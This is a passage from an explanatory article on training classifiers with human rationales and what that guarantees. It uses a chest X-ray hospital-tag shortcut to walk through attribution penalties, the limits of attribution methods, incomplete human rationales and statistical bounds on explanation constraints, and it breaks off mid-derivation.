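# What training on human explanations guarantees about a model's behaviour, and how to test it

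## How models are trained on human explanations

To train most classifiers, a developer collects inputs, people label each one with the correct answer, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match those labels. Some developers also collect people's reasons for their labels. A radiologist who labels an X-ray "pneumonia" can also draw a box around the cloudy patch in the lung, and a moderator who labels a post as hateful can highlight the words that make it so. A reason given in this way is called a *rationale*, and it can be a highlighted part of the input or a written sentence. *Explanation-based training* is any training that uses human rationales in addition to labels, demonstrations or rewards. Developers often infer that the resulting model makes decisions the way the person would.

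### The hospital tag

A developer who wants to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays might pool training images from two hospitals, one of which has far more pneumonia patients. Technicians place a small metal tag at the edge of each image to mark left or right, and each hospital's tag has its own design. A classifier can then score well by responding either to the lungs or to the tag, which identifies the hospital and therefore indicates how likely pneumonia is.

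Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image classifiers on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% of images showed pneumonia, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A rule that ranked patients only by hospital reached 0.861 on the pooled test images. The classifier trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the same images, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

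The researchers then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between Mount Sinai and the NIH, with the overall rate fixed at 5%. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the classifier scored 0.739 on pooled test images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 on those from Indiana. As the hospital became a stronger predictor of pneumonia, the classifier's score rose on the pooled images and fell on the Indiana images.

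The tag is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the intended task. The move to Indiana is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives later. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists other shortcuts, including pen marks on photographs of skin lesions and chest drains in images of collapsed lungs. A drain is the treatment, so it appears only after a doctor has found the problem. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of drain shortcuts in a newer medical model that learned from images and reports together, though three of the five images they checked by eye contained a drain despite a "no drain" label.

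When the tag and the state of the lungs both predict the label perfectly in training, the labels can't be used to tell whether a model has learned a lung rule or a tag rule. Both rules give the same output on every training image, so they have the same ordinary training loss, which depends only on outputs and labels. Fresh test images from the same hospitals don't help, because they carry the same correlation. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem as labelled data that under-specifies the task.

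In the real data, the pooled classifier scored 0.931 on images from both hospitals, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. As Zech and colleagues suggest, this is probably because much of its pooled score came from telling the hospitals apart. A model trained on labels of this kind scores better if it uses the tag to identify the hospital.

A radiologist who marks the lungs supplies the missing information about which region justifies the label. The mark rules out the tag as the reason, but a model might still identify the hospital from the lungs and use that to predict the label. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Scanner settings and image compression leave traces throughout an image, quite possibly inside the lungs too.

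### A penalty on attributions

The classical way to use the radiologist's mark is to compare it with an explanation computed from the model. This requires an *attribution method*, a procedure that scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Two are common in this literature:

- *Input gradients* measure sensitivity. Brighten one pixel very slightly and record how much the output changes relative to the size of the nudge. Calculus gives this number for all pixels at once.
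- *Attention* weights occur inside many text models, where they set how strongly each word's internal representation feeds into the next stage of the computation. The weights add up to one, so researchers can treat them as importance scores.

The developer then adds an *explanation loss*, a penalty for disagreement between the attributions and the human rationale. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the general form, which in simplified notation is

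$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \cdot L_{\text{explanation}}$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and the number $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts.

For example, a model might use only three features of an X-ray: cloudiness in the lungs, an enlarged heart and the hospital tag. One pneumonia patient has all three, so the input is (1, 1, 1). The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score $s$, then turns the score into a probability of pneumonia, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The task loss is $-\ln p$. The input gradient of the score is the list of weights. Because the radiologist marked only the lungs, the explanation loss is the sum of the squared gradients for the heart and the tag. With $\lambda = 0.1$, three possible models compare as follows.

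| Model | Weights (lungs, heart, tag) | Probability | Task loss | Explanation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs only | (2, 0, 0) | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0 | 0.127 |
| Lungs and tag | (1, 0, 1) | 0.881 | 0.127 | 1 | 0.227 |
| Tag only | (0, 0, 2) | 0.881 | 0.127 | 4 | 0.527 |

The three models have equal loss until we add the explanation loss, which gives the lungs-only model the lowest total. This example makes the method look more reliable than it would be with a neural network, because the model here is linear. Its gradient is the same for every input, so a zero weight on the tag means the tag never matters. A neural network's gradient changes from one input to the next, so a zero gradient on the tag at a training image doesn't guarantee that the tag has no effect on other images.

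### "Right for the right reasons"

This version of the idea goes back to *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017). Earlier researchers had built human rationales into particular kinds of text classifier, but Ross and colleagues offered a penalty that works for any model with computable gradients. They called a model right for the right reasons if the rules it has learned generalise well and conform to what experts know about the problem.

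Their best-known test uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their small network classified 98% of training digits and 96% of test digits correctly on the ordinary images. They then made a decoy version by adding a four-by-four-pixel grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Training accuracy rose to 99.6% and test accuracy fell to 55%. The square corresponds to the hospital tag, and the random shades to Indiana.

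Next they marked the squares as irrelevant in the training images and penalised the squared input gradients there. Test accuracy returned to its level on the ordinary dataset. They got a similar result after attaching irrelevant measurements of iris flowers to tumour records. Removing the flower data at test time cut accuracy from 92% to 81% for the model trained without the penalty, but made almost no difference for the model trained with it.

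These experiments show that the method can work when someone knows the shortcut and can point to it. Ross and colleagues had planted the squares themselves, so their masks were perfect. Their premise was that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining the explanations should change the behaviour to match. Input gradients are faithful in a narrow sense, since they describe how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. Ross and colleagues acknowledged that gradients can be zero far from the boundary between two classes, which makes them a poor guide to which features matter overall.

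They penalised gradients in irrelevant areas and left relevant areas alone, because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. Other methods constrain the relevant areas too. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) compares the pattern of scores across all the words of a post with the pattern of human highlights, and penalises any mismatch. *X-MuTeST* (2026), also on hate speech, pushes attention weights towards the words people marked, then in a second stage replaces the human marks with targets generated from the model, so the rationale is no longer strictly human.

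Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult. Developers usually pick such settings by how well the model performs on held-out validation data. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* tried nine values from 0.001 to 10 and chose between them by validation F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms against the model. Ross and colleagues had warned against this method when the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, because a model that uses the shortcut will then score well. They recommended raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are about the same size. If $\lambda$ is far too high, the task loss becomes negligible and the model does no better than guessing. The two parts can also pull the parameters in opposite directions. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) says that such methods often fail to beat ordinary training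 on test accuracy for image classifiers, and gives this conflict as one reason.

### Changed inputs, required outputs and documents

A developer can use the same radiologist's mark without computing any attributions, by editing the training images. Dembinsky and colleagues tested an objective called sufficiency, which trains the model on a version of the image that keeps only the marked object. For the X-ray, this means blanking out everything except the lungs and keeping the label. They also tested an objective called uncertainty, which removes the marked object and penalises a confident prediction from what remains. Heo and colleagues vary the irrelevant pixels during training while keeping the label fixed.

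The rationale can also become something the model must produce. A language model might have to write "pneumonia, because the lower right lung is cloudy" instead of the single word. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) sets out a recent version for questions about images. Each training example has an input $x$, a correct answer $A$ and a rationale $R$ constructed afterwards to fit that answer. The model trains on both orders, rationale first and answer first:

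$$L = -\big(\mathbb{E}[\log P(R, A \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}[\log P(A, R \mid x)]\big)$$

Each term gets smaller as the model assigns a higher probability to the target text. Because these models generate text from left to right, a rationale can influence the answer only if it comes first. Neither term measures what the answer depended on. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) reviews research in which the results of this kind of training vary with the task and the model.

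The explanation a model is trained to produce need not be text. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis*, had radiologists draw boxes around signs of disease on 34,501 chest X-rays, then trained one model to predict the boxes and another from yes-or-no labels alone. Both performed about as well as radiologists on the original hospital's images. On an outside Spanish dataset, the box-trained model detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78, against 0.55 for the other. This large gap is consistent with the boxes having discouraged shortcuts, but the two models also had different architectures and received images at different resolutions, so the boxes may not explain all of it.

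Finally, a developer can train a language model on documents that explain why a rule exists, or on demonstrations that include the reasons for an action. A *constitution*, a document that states how a language model should behave, may include such reasons. In the X-ray example, a document would explain that a hospital tag shows where a patient was treated and is therefore not evidence of illness.

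### When an explanation adds information

Hase and Bansal (2021), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, bring much of this variety into one framework. For them an explanation is whatever a person would say when asked, "Why does data point x have label y?" They treat training as a search for the parameters $\theta$ that are most probable given inputs $X$ and labels $Y$:

$$p(\theta \mid X, Y) \propto p(Y \mid X, \theta)\, p(\theta)$$

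Explanations can enter this formula in three places. They can be *targets* that the model learns to predict along with $Y$, like the written rationale. They can be *inputs* that the model uses along with $X$ to make predictions. They can also shape the *prior* $p(\theta)$, which favours some models over others before the labels are taken into account. Hase and Bansal place the attribution penalty in this third group. Using an explanation in the prior requires an interpretation, which is a rule that turns the explanation into a statement about the model. For example, researchers may choose to interpret a radiologist's box as meaning that gradients outside it should be zero.

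Researchers who favoured using explanations as inputs tested the idea on an artificial task. Each example was a sequence of 20 integers, and its label depended on whether one particular integer appeared more often than another. Two code numbers at the start determined which pair to count, and the example's explanation gave the meaning of the code. With 5,000 training examples, a language model that never saw explanations reached about 62% accuracy, while one that could retrieve explanations from earlier examples reached 98%. Without explanations, training on ten times as many examples raised accuracy only to 87%.

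On three real language datasets, however, retrieved explanations produced no statistically significant improvement at any training size. On the full set of e-SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with written explanations, accuracy went from 91.06% to 91.41%, within the margin of error. Hase and Bansal argue that an explanation helps only if it lets the model infer something it could not already infer from the input. For retrieval to help, the link from a new case to the right explanations must also be easy to compute, the explanations must be relevant to examples other than their own, and the model must be able to learn how to interpret them. The retrieval system and the classifier must also each be reasonably good before training of the other begins.

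Hase and Bansal also tested a situation like that of the hospital tag, arranging the training data so that a causal feature and an irrelevant one always agreed. They then supplied explanations, but these did not lead the model to choose the causal feature. Its test accuracy stayed around 75%, which is what it would get by answering yes whenever either feature was present. The penalty did work on the decoy digits, which also had a near-perfect shortcut. This is probably because Ross and colleagues wrote the meaning of the mask into the loss by hand, while Hase and Bansal's model had to learn what its explanations meant from data that fitted the wrong reading equally well. Their model was small even by the standards of 2021, and they expected language models with more extensive pretraining to interpret explanations better.

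### What each route leaves open

The developer of the X-ray classifier wants to make a claim about *reliance*, which is how much the output depends on the lungs or the tag. This can be measured by changing or removing them. A low value on any of the training losses above doesn't by itself show how much the model relies on either. An attribution penalty can improve *plausibility*, the match between the model's explanation and the human rationale, without improving *faithfulness*, how accurately the explanation reflects what determined the output. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained models with expert-drawn masks and found no strong correspondence between how far the attributions moved towards the marked features and how well the models generalised. Training on edited images covers only the edits that someone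 thought to make. A model can also learn to write a radiologist's sentence, or learn the contents of a page about hospital tags, without its diagnosis depending on either.

For each route, if training succeeds by its own measure, what does that guarantee about the classifier's output on an X-ray from another hospital, and what would still need a separate proof or test?

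## From matching explanations to human-like behaviour: the argument and its premises

If the attribution penalty works, the X-ray classifier's attributions fall inside the radiologist's boxes. Its developer might then say that it diagnoses pneumonia as a radiologist would. That claim can mean at least four things:

- *Same answers*: on images like those in training, the model gives the label the radiologist would give.
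- *Same explanation*: the model's attributions or written reasons match what the radiologist marked or wrote.
- *Same evidence*: the model's output depends on the same parts of the image as the radiologist's judgement, whatever rule combines them.
- *Same response*: after any change in a stated set, such as swapping the tag or clearing one lung, the model gives the label the radiologist would give to the changed image. Leaving the image alone counts as one of the changes.

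Only one of these implies another without conditions.

| If the model has the | does it have the | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| same answers | same explanation? | No | A model uses only the tag, and its attributions fall on the tag. |
| same answers | same evidence? | No | The tag model is right on every familiar image. |
| same answers | same response? | No | Swapping the tag changes the tag model's diagnosis. |
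| same explanation | same answers? | No | A model marks the cloudy patch and outputs "healthy". |
| same explanation | same evidence? | No | One component draws a box around the lungs while another diagnoses from the tag. |
| same explanation | same response? | No | In that two-component model, a new tag changes the diagnosis but not the box. |
| same evidence | same answers? | No | A model uses only cloudiness, but needs twice as much of it as the radiologist does. |
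| same evidence | same explanation? | No | A model uses the lungs, but a noisy attribution method highlights the image border. |
| same evidence | same response? | No | The radiologist diagnoses pneumonia if either lung is cloudy, and the model only if both are. |
| same response | same answers? | Yes | The unchanged image belongs to the set. |
| same response | same explanation? | No | A model gives the right label for every changed image and prints an irrelevant reason. |
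| same response | same evidence? | Only for evidence the changes cover | If no change touches the tag, the model may still use it. |

A model can even match the radiologist's answers, explanation and evidence in training and still respond differently to new images. Suppose that in every training image the lungs are either both cloudy or both clear. A model that diagnoses pneumonia only when both lungs are cloudy then agrees with the radiologist on every training label, and both use and mark the lungs. But when a patient has pneumonia in only one lung, the radiologist diagnoses it and the model does not.

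The same-response claim is usually the one that matters to a hospital that plans to use the classifier on its own patients, because the hospital's images will differ from the training images in ways the developer didn't choose.

### The argument step by step

Developers rarely write out the inference from matching explanations to human-like behaviour. It needs four premises:

1. *Match*: on the images tested, the model's explanation matches the human rationale.
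2. *Faithfulness*: the explanation accurately reflects what determined the model's output.
3. *Completeness*: the rationale contains what the person used.
4. *Extension*: agreement on the sampled images carries over to other images, including changed ones.

The conclusion is that the model will act as the person would. If match, faithfulness and completeness all hold, the model and the person use the same evidence on the sampled images. Extension must then establish that they also use the same evidence on new images and combine it by the same rule. The model that required two cloudy lungs failed because it combined the evidence by a different rule.

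An explanation loss measures only how closely a model's explanations match human ones, so faithfulness needs separate evidence. This is also true of written reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator that learns from human explanations to explain a model's decisions. The generator's explanations may be highly plausible, but this design doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

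### What attributions reveal about behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show how much a developer can infer about a model's behaviour from its attributions when the attribution method has two properties. Both properties involve a baseline $\mu$, a set of reference inputs such as the training data or a single black image. Here $\Phi_j(f,\mu,x)$ is the attribution that a method gives to feature $j$ of input $x$ in model $f$.

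A method is *complete* if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on $x$ and its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

A method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients, two popular methods, have both properties. SHAP averages the effect of fixing a feature at its actual value over all combinations of the other features. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input.

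The difficulty shows up in a hypothetical model that adds a lung score to a tag score, where the tag score depends only on the tag's brightness, from 0 to 1. The tag in this image has brightness 0.6, and the baseline is a black tag with brightness 0. By linearity, the lung score doesn't affect the tag's attribution, so by completeness that attribution is the tag score at 0.6 minus the tag score at 0. Here are three possible tag scores.

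| Tag score | At 0 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | At 0.7 | Attribution to the tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steep near this image | 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Raised, but flat near this image | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The flat and steep scores give the tag the same attribution, although making the tag slightly brighter changes the output only in the steep case. The raised score gives the tag a large attribution even though small changes in brightness have no effect. In this additive model, the attribution correctly gives the effect of blackening the tag, but not the effects of other changes.

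Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. Pick an input, a feature, a range around the feature's current value, and any behaviour over that range. For every possible attribution value, some model in the class has exactly that behaviour and exactly that attribution. Now suppose a user has to decide between two behaviours, such as "ignores the tag" and "responds to the tag", from the attributions alone. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting a response when there is one, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly reporting that there is none. The theorem says that

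$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

The theorem requires that the feature can take values outside the chosen range and that the baseline includes some of them. The class of models must also be rich enough to contain the chosen behaviour inside the range, joined to simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and the usual attribution methods recover linear models correctly. The result concerns the worst case over the whole class. An explanation loss makes some models in the class more likely than others, so the theorem doesn't rule out that attributions are more informative after such training, but someone would have to show that they are.

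The result applies to practical tasks. One is recourse, where a loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering some feature would improve the chance of approval. Another is finding spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, an example from Bilodeau and colleagues that is close to the hospital tag. They also studied a very simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, and found that, under their conditions, the sign of a complete and linear attribution gave the wrong direction of change at least a quarter of the time.

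They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with how the networks' outputs changed when one feature was varied at a time. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two related methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. Each image feature was a single pixel, which is harder to test and less useful than a whole lung, and none of the networks was trained with an explanation loss. The experiments therefore show that the problem occurs in ordinary networks, but not how often it persists after training on explanations.

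Gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover the penalty that Ross and colleagues used. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether an output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes, but a different hospital's tag is a large change. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) explains why gradients reveal little about such changes. The paper calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the prediction, measured by how well models in the set can fit random labels. For a linear model, one output and its gradient determine the whole function. But if the function may also have tiny, steep ripples, the gradient at a point may reflect only a ripple. Gradients are therefore uninformative when the model could be any bounded differentiable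 function. They become informative if the model's slope and curvature are known to be small, or if the developer can vouch for the explanation throughout a neighbourhood of the input. These proofs concern tabular data, and the paper leaves a close study of images to future work.

Günther and colleagues also review earlier studies showing that people can deliberately alter many kinds of explanation while barely changing the model's behaviour.

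Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether a pixel matters, choose $n$ random values for it within the range, run the model on each, and see whether the output moves. Suppose the output can't change faster than $L$ times the change in the pixel. Then the test never gives a false alarm, and it detects a change of at least $\varepsilon$ over a range of size $\delta$ with probability

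$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a 92% chance of detection for one pixel. For ten pixels that can vary together, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that exceeding 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so an exhaustive search is impractical for a tag of any size. A developer who only wants to know what happens when one hospital's tag replaces another's needs two runs per image.

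### What people leave out of their rationales

Even a perfectly faithful explanation that matches the radiologist's box could mislead the developer if the radiologist also used information from outside the box. For example, a radiologist might consider the size of the heart but mark only the lungs. If training succeeded in making the model ignore everything outside the box, the model would ignore heart size and so differ from the radiologist.

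Human explanations are likely to leave things out. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which draws on social science research, says that people typically infer the causes of what they explain because they have no direct access to them. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (2021) points out that people are often unaware of their own biases and so can't report them, that they don't spell out every step of their reasoning, and that they can give explanations even for wrong labels. The purpose of an explanation also affects what people leave out. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists teaching, assigning blame and persuasion among the uses of human explanations. A radiologist teaching a student might mark the clearest sign of disease and leave out subtler ones that affected the diagnosis.

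To find out directly what a person used, researchers could alter the input and ask the person for a new judgement. They have more often used models to study the related question of whether the highlighted words contain enough information to predict the label, and how much information the remaining words contain. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, measured both on six text datasets. *Sufficiency* is high if the model stays confident in its prediction when given only the highlighted words. *Comprehensiveness* is high if the model loses confidence when given only the remaining words.

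Human rationales didn't reliably score well on either. For RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, comprehensiveness was between 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case the task was to check the release year of the album *No Way Out*, but the highlighted words omitted the title. In another, an annotator marked only one of two personal attacks in a comment, so removing the marked words left the other attack in place and barely affected the model's confidence.

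Some of these gaps come from the annotators' instructions. The people who annotated film reviews were not told to mark all the evidence, while those who annotated Wikipedia comments had to mark every personal attack. If a comment contained no attack, they had nothing to mark. A highlight can't show that the reason for a label is the absence of something, so a radiologist who sees a healthy chest also has nothing to mark.

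One of the datasets in *What to Learn, and How* (Carton, Kanoria and Tan, 2021) is MultiRC, which consists of passages with questions and proposed answers. The model has to say whether each answer is true. The language model BERT was right 68% of the time with the full passage and 74% with only the sentences people had highlighted. In one passage, Susan calls all her friends to invite them to a party, and the question is how many people she called. BERT got this wrong with the full passage but right with the highlights, which directed it to the number of friends.

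In the remaining 26% of cases, the model was wrong when it saw only the highlights. With the full passage, it would have been right in 27% of those cases, or about 7% of all cases. The highlights therefore corrected errors in about 13% of all cases and introduced errors in about 7%. Some failures might have occurred because a passage with most of its words missing is unlike anything in the training data. But when the researchers also trained BERT on highlighted passages, it still failed on more than 20% of cases.

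The highlighted words lost their advantage over the full passage once the researchers had randomly deleted about 40% of them, while adding the same number of irrelevant words had a much smaller effect. Developers who collect rationales for training should therefore probably ask people to mark too much rather than too little.

A high score can also be misleading. On e-SNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate, BERT was almost perfectly accurate when given only the highlights, after training on highlighted text. Carton, Kanoria and Tan attribute this to the annotation rules, which differed between labels. Carton, Rathore and Tan had found that people marked close to 40% of the words when one sentence followed from the other, but only 16% when the relation was neutral. The amount of highlighting could therefore reveal the answer even if the marked words didn't. In the published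 version of their paper, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2022) call this label leakage and warn that it affects estimates of how much information rationales contain.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* challenges the measure itself. The score here is the model's confidence in the correct label given the full text, minus its confidence given only the highlights. Researchers usually take a score near zero to mean that the highlights are enough. The study found that scores depended heavily on the model. Across tasks, BERT was on average more confident with the full text, and the newer ModernBERT with only the highlights. The texts with the highest scores, whose highlights should have been the least informative, generally got more correct predictions than those with the lowest. The study concludes that the score mainly captures how the unmarked words affect the prediction. However, the link between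 high scores and correct predictions follows partly from the definition, because a large positive score is possible only if the model is confident in the correct label given the full text.

The study also compared two ways of combining highlights from several annotators of the same hateful or offensive posts. All four models came closer to their full-text confidence when given the words that at least one annotator had marked than when given only the words that all of them had marked. Words that some annotators left out therefore seem to carry useful information, and a single strict annotator would miss some of it.

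Highlighted words, then, often contain much of the evidence for a label and sometimes work better than the full text, but they may not contain all of it. These studies also measure what a model can do with the words, not whether the annotators used only those words.

### Useful evidence without proof

A defender of explanation-based training can accept all this and still argue that an incomplete rationale can be useful. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* makes this point about language tasks, although it also raises doubts about human explanations. On four of the six datasets in Carton, Rathore and Tan's study, models that saw only the highlights beat models that saw the full text in at least one of two set-ups. Explanation-based training can capture some of this benefit. The best of the methods that Carton, Kanoria and Tan tried raised accuracy on MultiRC from 68.1% to 71.2%,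 although the gain on e-SNLI was only about 0.4 points. These models got better at giving the same answers as people, which doesn't require them to reason as people do.

Plausibility may also be a rough guide to faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found that the two were positively correlated for written explanations on two datasets. But the sample was small, and larger models tended to write better explanations in general, which could account for some of the correlation.

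A developer can reasonably count a match as evidence that a model relies on the lungs if lung-reliant models match more often than tag-reliant ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all candidate models rely on the lungs and half on the tag. If 80% of the lung-reliant models and 10% of the tag-reliant ones match the radiologist's boxes, a match raises the probability of lung reliance from 50% to 89%. Now suppose the developer trains the models to match, and the rates rise to 99% and 90%. A match then raises the probability only to 52%.

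Training might also make reliance on the lungs more common, as intended, but the match alone can't show by how much. Viviano and colleagues found that attributions and generalisation corresponded only weakly, which suggests that the increase is sometimes small.

### Which tests address which premise

A developer can check whether the model's explanations match human rationales on a fresh random sample of images. Statistical bounds can then extend the result to other images from the same source, but not to images from another hospital.

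Researchers can test faithfulness by changing or removing evidence. They can also use an attribution method that wasn't used in training to reveal a model that satisfies only the method in its explanation loss, though the new method may have the same weaknesses as the original. For written explanations, they can measure *simulatability*, which is how well an observer who has read an explanation predicts the model's output on other inputs. For a language model that has learned the reasons behind a rule, they can test a case where the rule's wording applies but its reason doesn't.

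Researchers need to test completeness on people. For example, they could blank out or alter the parts of an X-ray that a radiologist left unmarked and see whether the diagnosis changes.

For extension, a developer needs either images from elsewhere or a *certificate*, a proof that a model's output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated set. A certificate about the tag doesn't depend on attributions, so it can hold even if the model's explanations are unfaithful, but it doesn't show that the output is what a radiologist would say. To test that, researchers can give the same altered images to the model and radiologists and compare their labels. This tests directly whether the model and radiologists respond the same way and needs none of the premises about explanations, but it covers only the kinds of alteration the researchers included.

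## Statistical guarantees that an explanation constraint holds on new inputs

A developer can easily check whether an attribution penalty worked on the X-rays that the radiologist annotated, but it is harder to know whether it will work on the next patient's X-ray. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) uses statistical learning theory to prove limits on how far a trained model will violate an explanation constraint on new inputs. It also shows when such a constraint reduces the number of labels needed for training.

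### Writing a rationale as a constraint

An *explanation functional* $g(h,x)$ is any rule that takes a model $h$ and an input $x$ and returns a list of numbers, such as the input gradients. The *constraint set* $C(x)$ represents the person's knowledge as the set of values that the explanation may take at $x$. The model satisfies the constraint at $x$ if $g(h,x)$ is in $C(x)$.

In the earlier example with three features (lungs, heart and tag), the constraint "only the lungs matter" allows any gradient of the form $(a, 0, 0)$. The lungs-only model, with gradient $(2,0,0)$, satisfies this constraint, but the model with gradient $(1,0,1)$ does not. A constraint can also be a comparison, for example that one feature must have a larger gradient than another.

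Next, the developer needs a *surrogate loss* $\phi(h,x)$, a number that is never negative and equals zero whenever the model satisfies the constraint. The simplest choice is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so that the average loss is the share of inputs on which the model violates the constraint. If $D$ is the distribution that the inputs come from, the expected explanation loss is

$$\phi(h,D) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[\phi(h,x)]$$

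Pukdee and colleagues call $h$ a *$\tau$-EPAC model* if this expected loss is at most $\tau$. EPAC stands for "explanation constraints probably approximately correct". The set of all such models is $\mathcal{H}_{\phi,\tau}$, a subset of the set of candidate models $\mathcal{H}$.

### From annotated inputs to new ones

A flexible model might satisfy the constraint on every annotated image and violate it everywhere else. How much this matters depends on the *Rademacher complexity* of the candidates, which measures how well they can fit random noise. To compute it, toss a coin for each of $k$ inputs and record +1 for heads and −1 for tails. Then find the function in the class whose values best follow the tosses, high on heads and low on tails. Multiply each value by its toss, average the products, and repeat with new tosses and inputs to get an overall average:

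$$R_k(\mathcal{G}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal{G}} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \sigma_i f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the result of toss $i$, and $\mathcal{G}$ contains one function for each candidate model that maps each input to the model's explanation loss. If $\mathcal{G}$ has only one function, the choice of function can't depend on the tosses, so the complexity is zero. If $\mathcal{G}$ can produce every pattern of zeros and ones on the inputs, then for any tosses some function is 1 on the inputs that got heads and 0 on those that got tails, so the complexity is 1/2.

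Proposition 3.1 applies when the $k$ annotated inputs are independent random draws from $D$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1. If a model's average explanation loss on those inputs is at most $\tau$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\phi(h,D) \le \tau + 2R_k(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}$$

The last term accounts for the chance that the annotated sample is unrepresentative. With 1,000 annotated inputs and $\delta = 0.05$, it is $\sqrt{4.38/2000}$, or about 0.047. With 100 inputs it is 0.15, and with 10,000 it is 0.015. If a model satisfies a yes-or-no constraint on all 1,000 annotated images, its violation rate on new images is therefore at most 0.047 plus twice the complexity term.

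The complexity term is small for linear models. Suppose the loss is the angle between the model's weights and some reference weights, divided by $\pi$ so that it stays between 0 and 1. Pukdee and colleagues' bound then becomes $R_k(\mathcal{G}) \le 1/(2\sqrt{k})$. With 1,000 annotated inputs, twice this is 0.032, and under the full bound a model with no measured error could have an expected loss of up to 0.078, an angle of about 14 degrees. This is correct but very loose. The angle must in fact be zero, because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere and one annotated input determines it.

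For a deep network, the bound may be useless. Pukdee and colleagues say only that $\mathcal{G}$ "can be extremely large". If the network can produce every pattern of satisfied and violated constraints on the annotated inputs, twice the complexity is 1. The proposition's upper bound on the loss is then above 1, so it excludes no possible value of a loss that lies between 0 and 1.

A developer can avoid this problem by setting aside some annotated images until training is over. The complexity term is needed because training chooses the model using the same images that measure its loss. With 1,000 held-out images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, shows that the true average loss exceeds the measured one by more than 0.039 with probability at most 5%. This holds for a network of any size. This bound checks the finished model, but it can't be used to predict how many annotations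 training will need.

### Fewer candidate models

Explanations can also help a model give correct answers. Suppose training considers only models whose average explanation loss on the annotated inputs is at most $\tau$, and picks the one with the fewest errors on $n$ labelled examples. Let $\text{err}_D(h)$ be the probability that $h$ gives the wrong label, let $h^*_t$ be the most accurate model with expected explanation loss at most $t$, and let

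$$\varepsilon_k = 2R_k(\mathcal{G}) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2k}}$$

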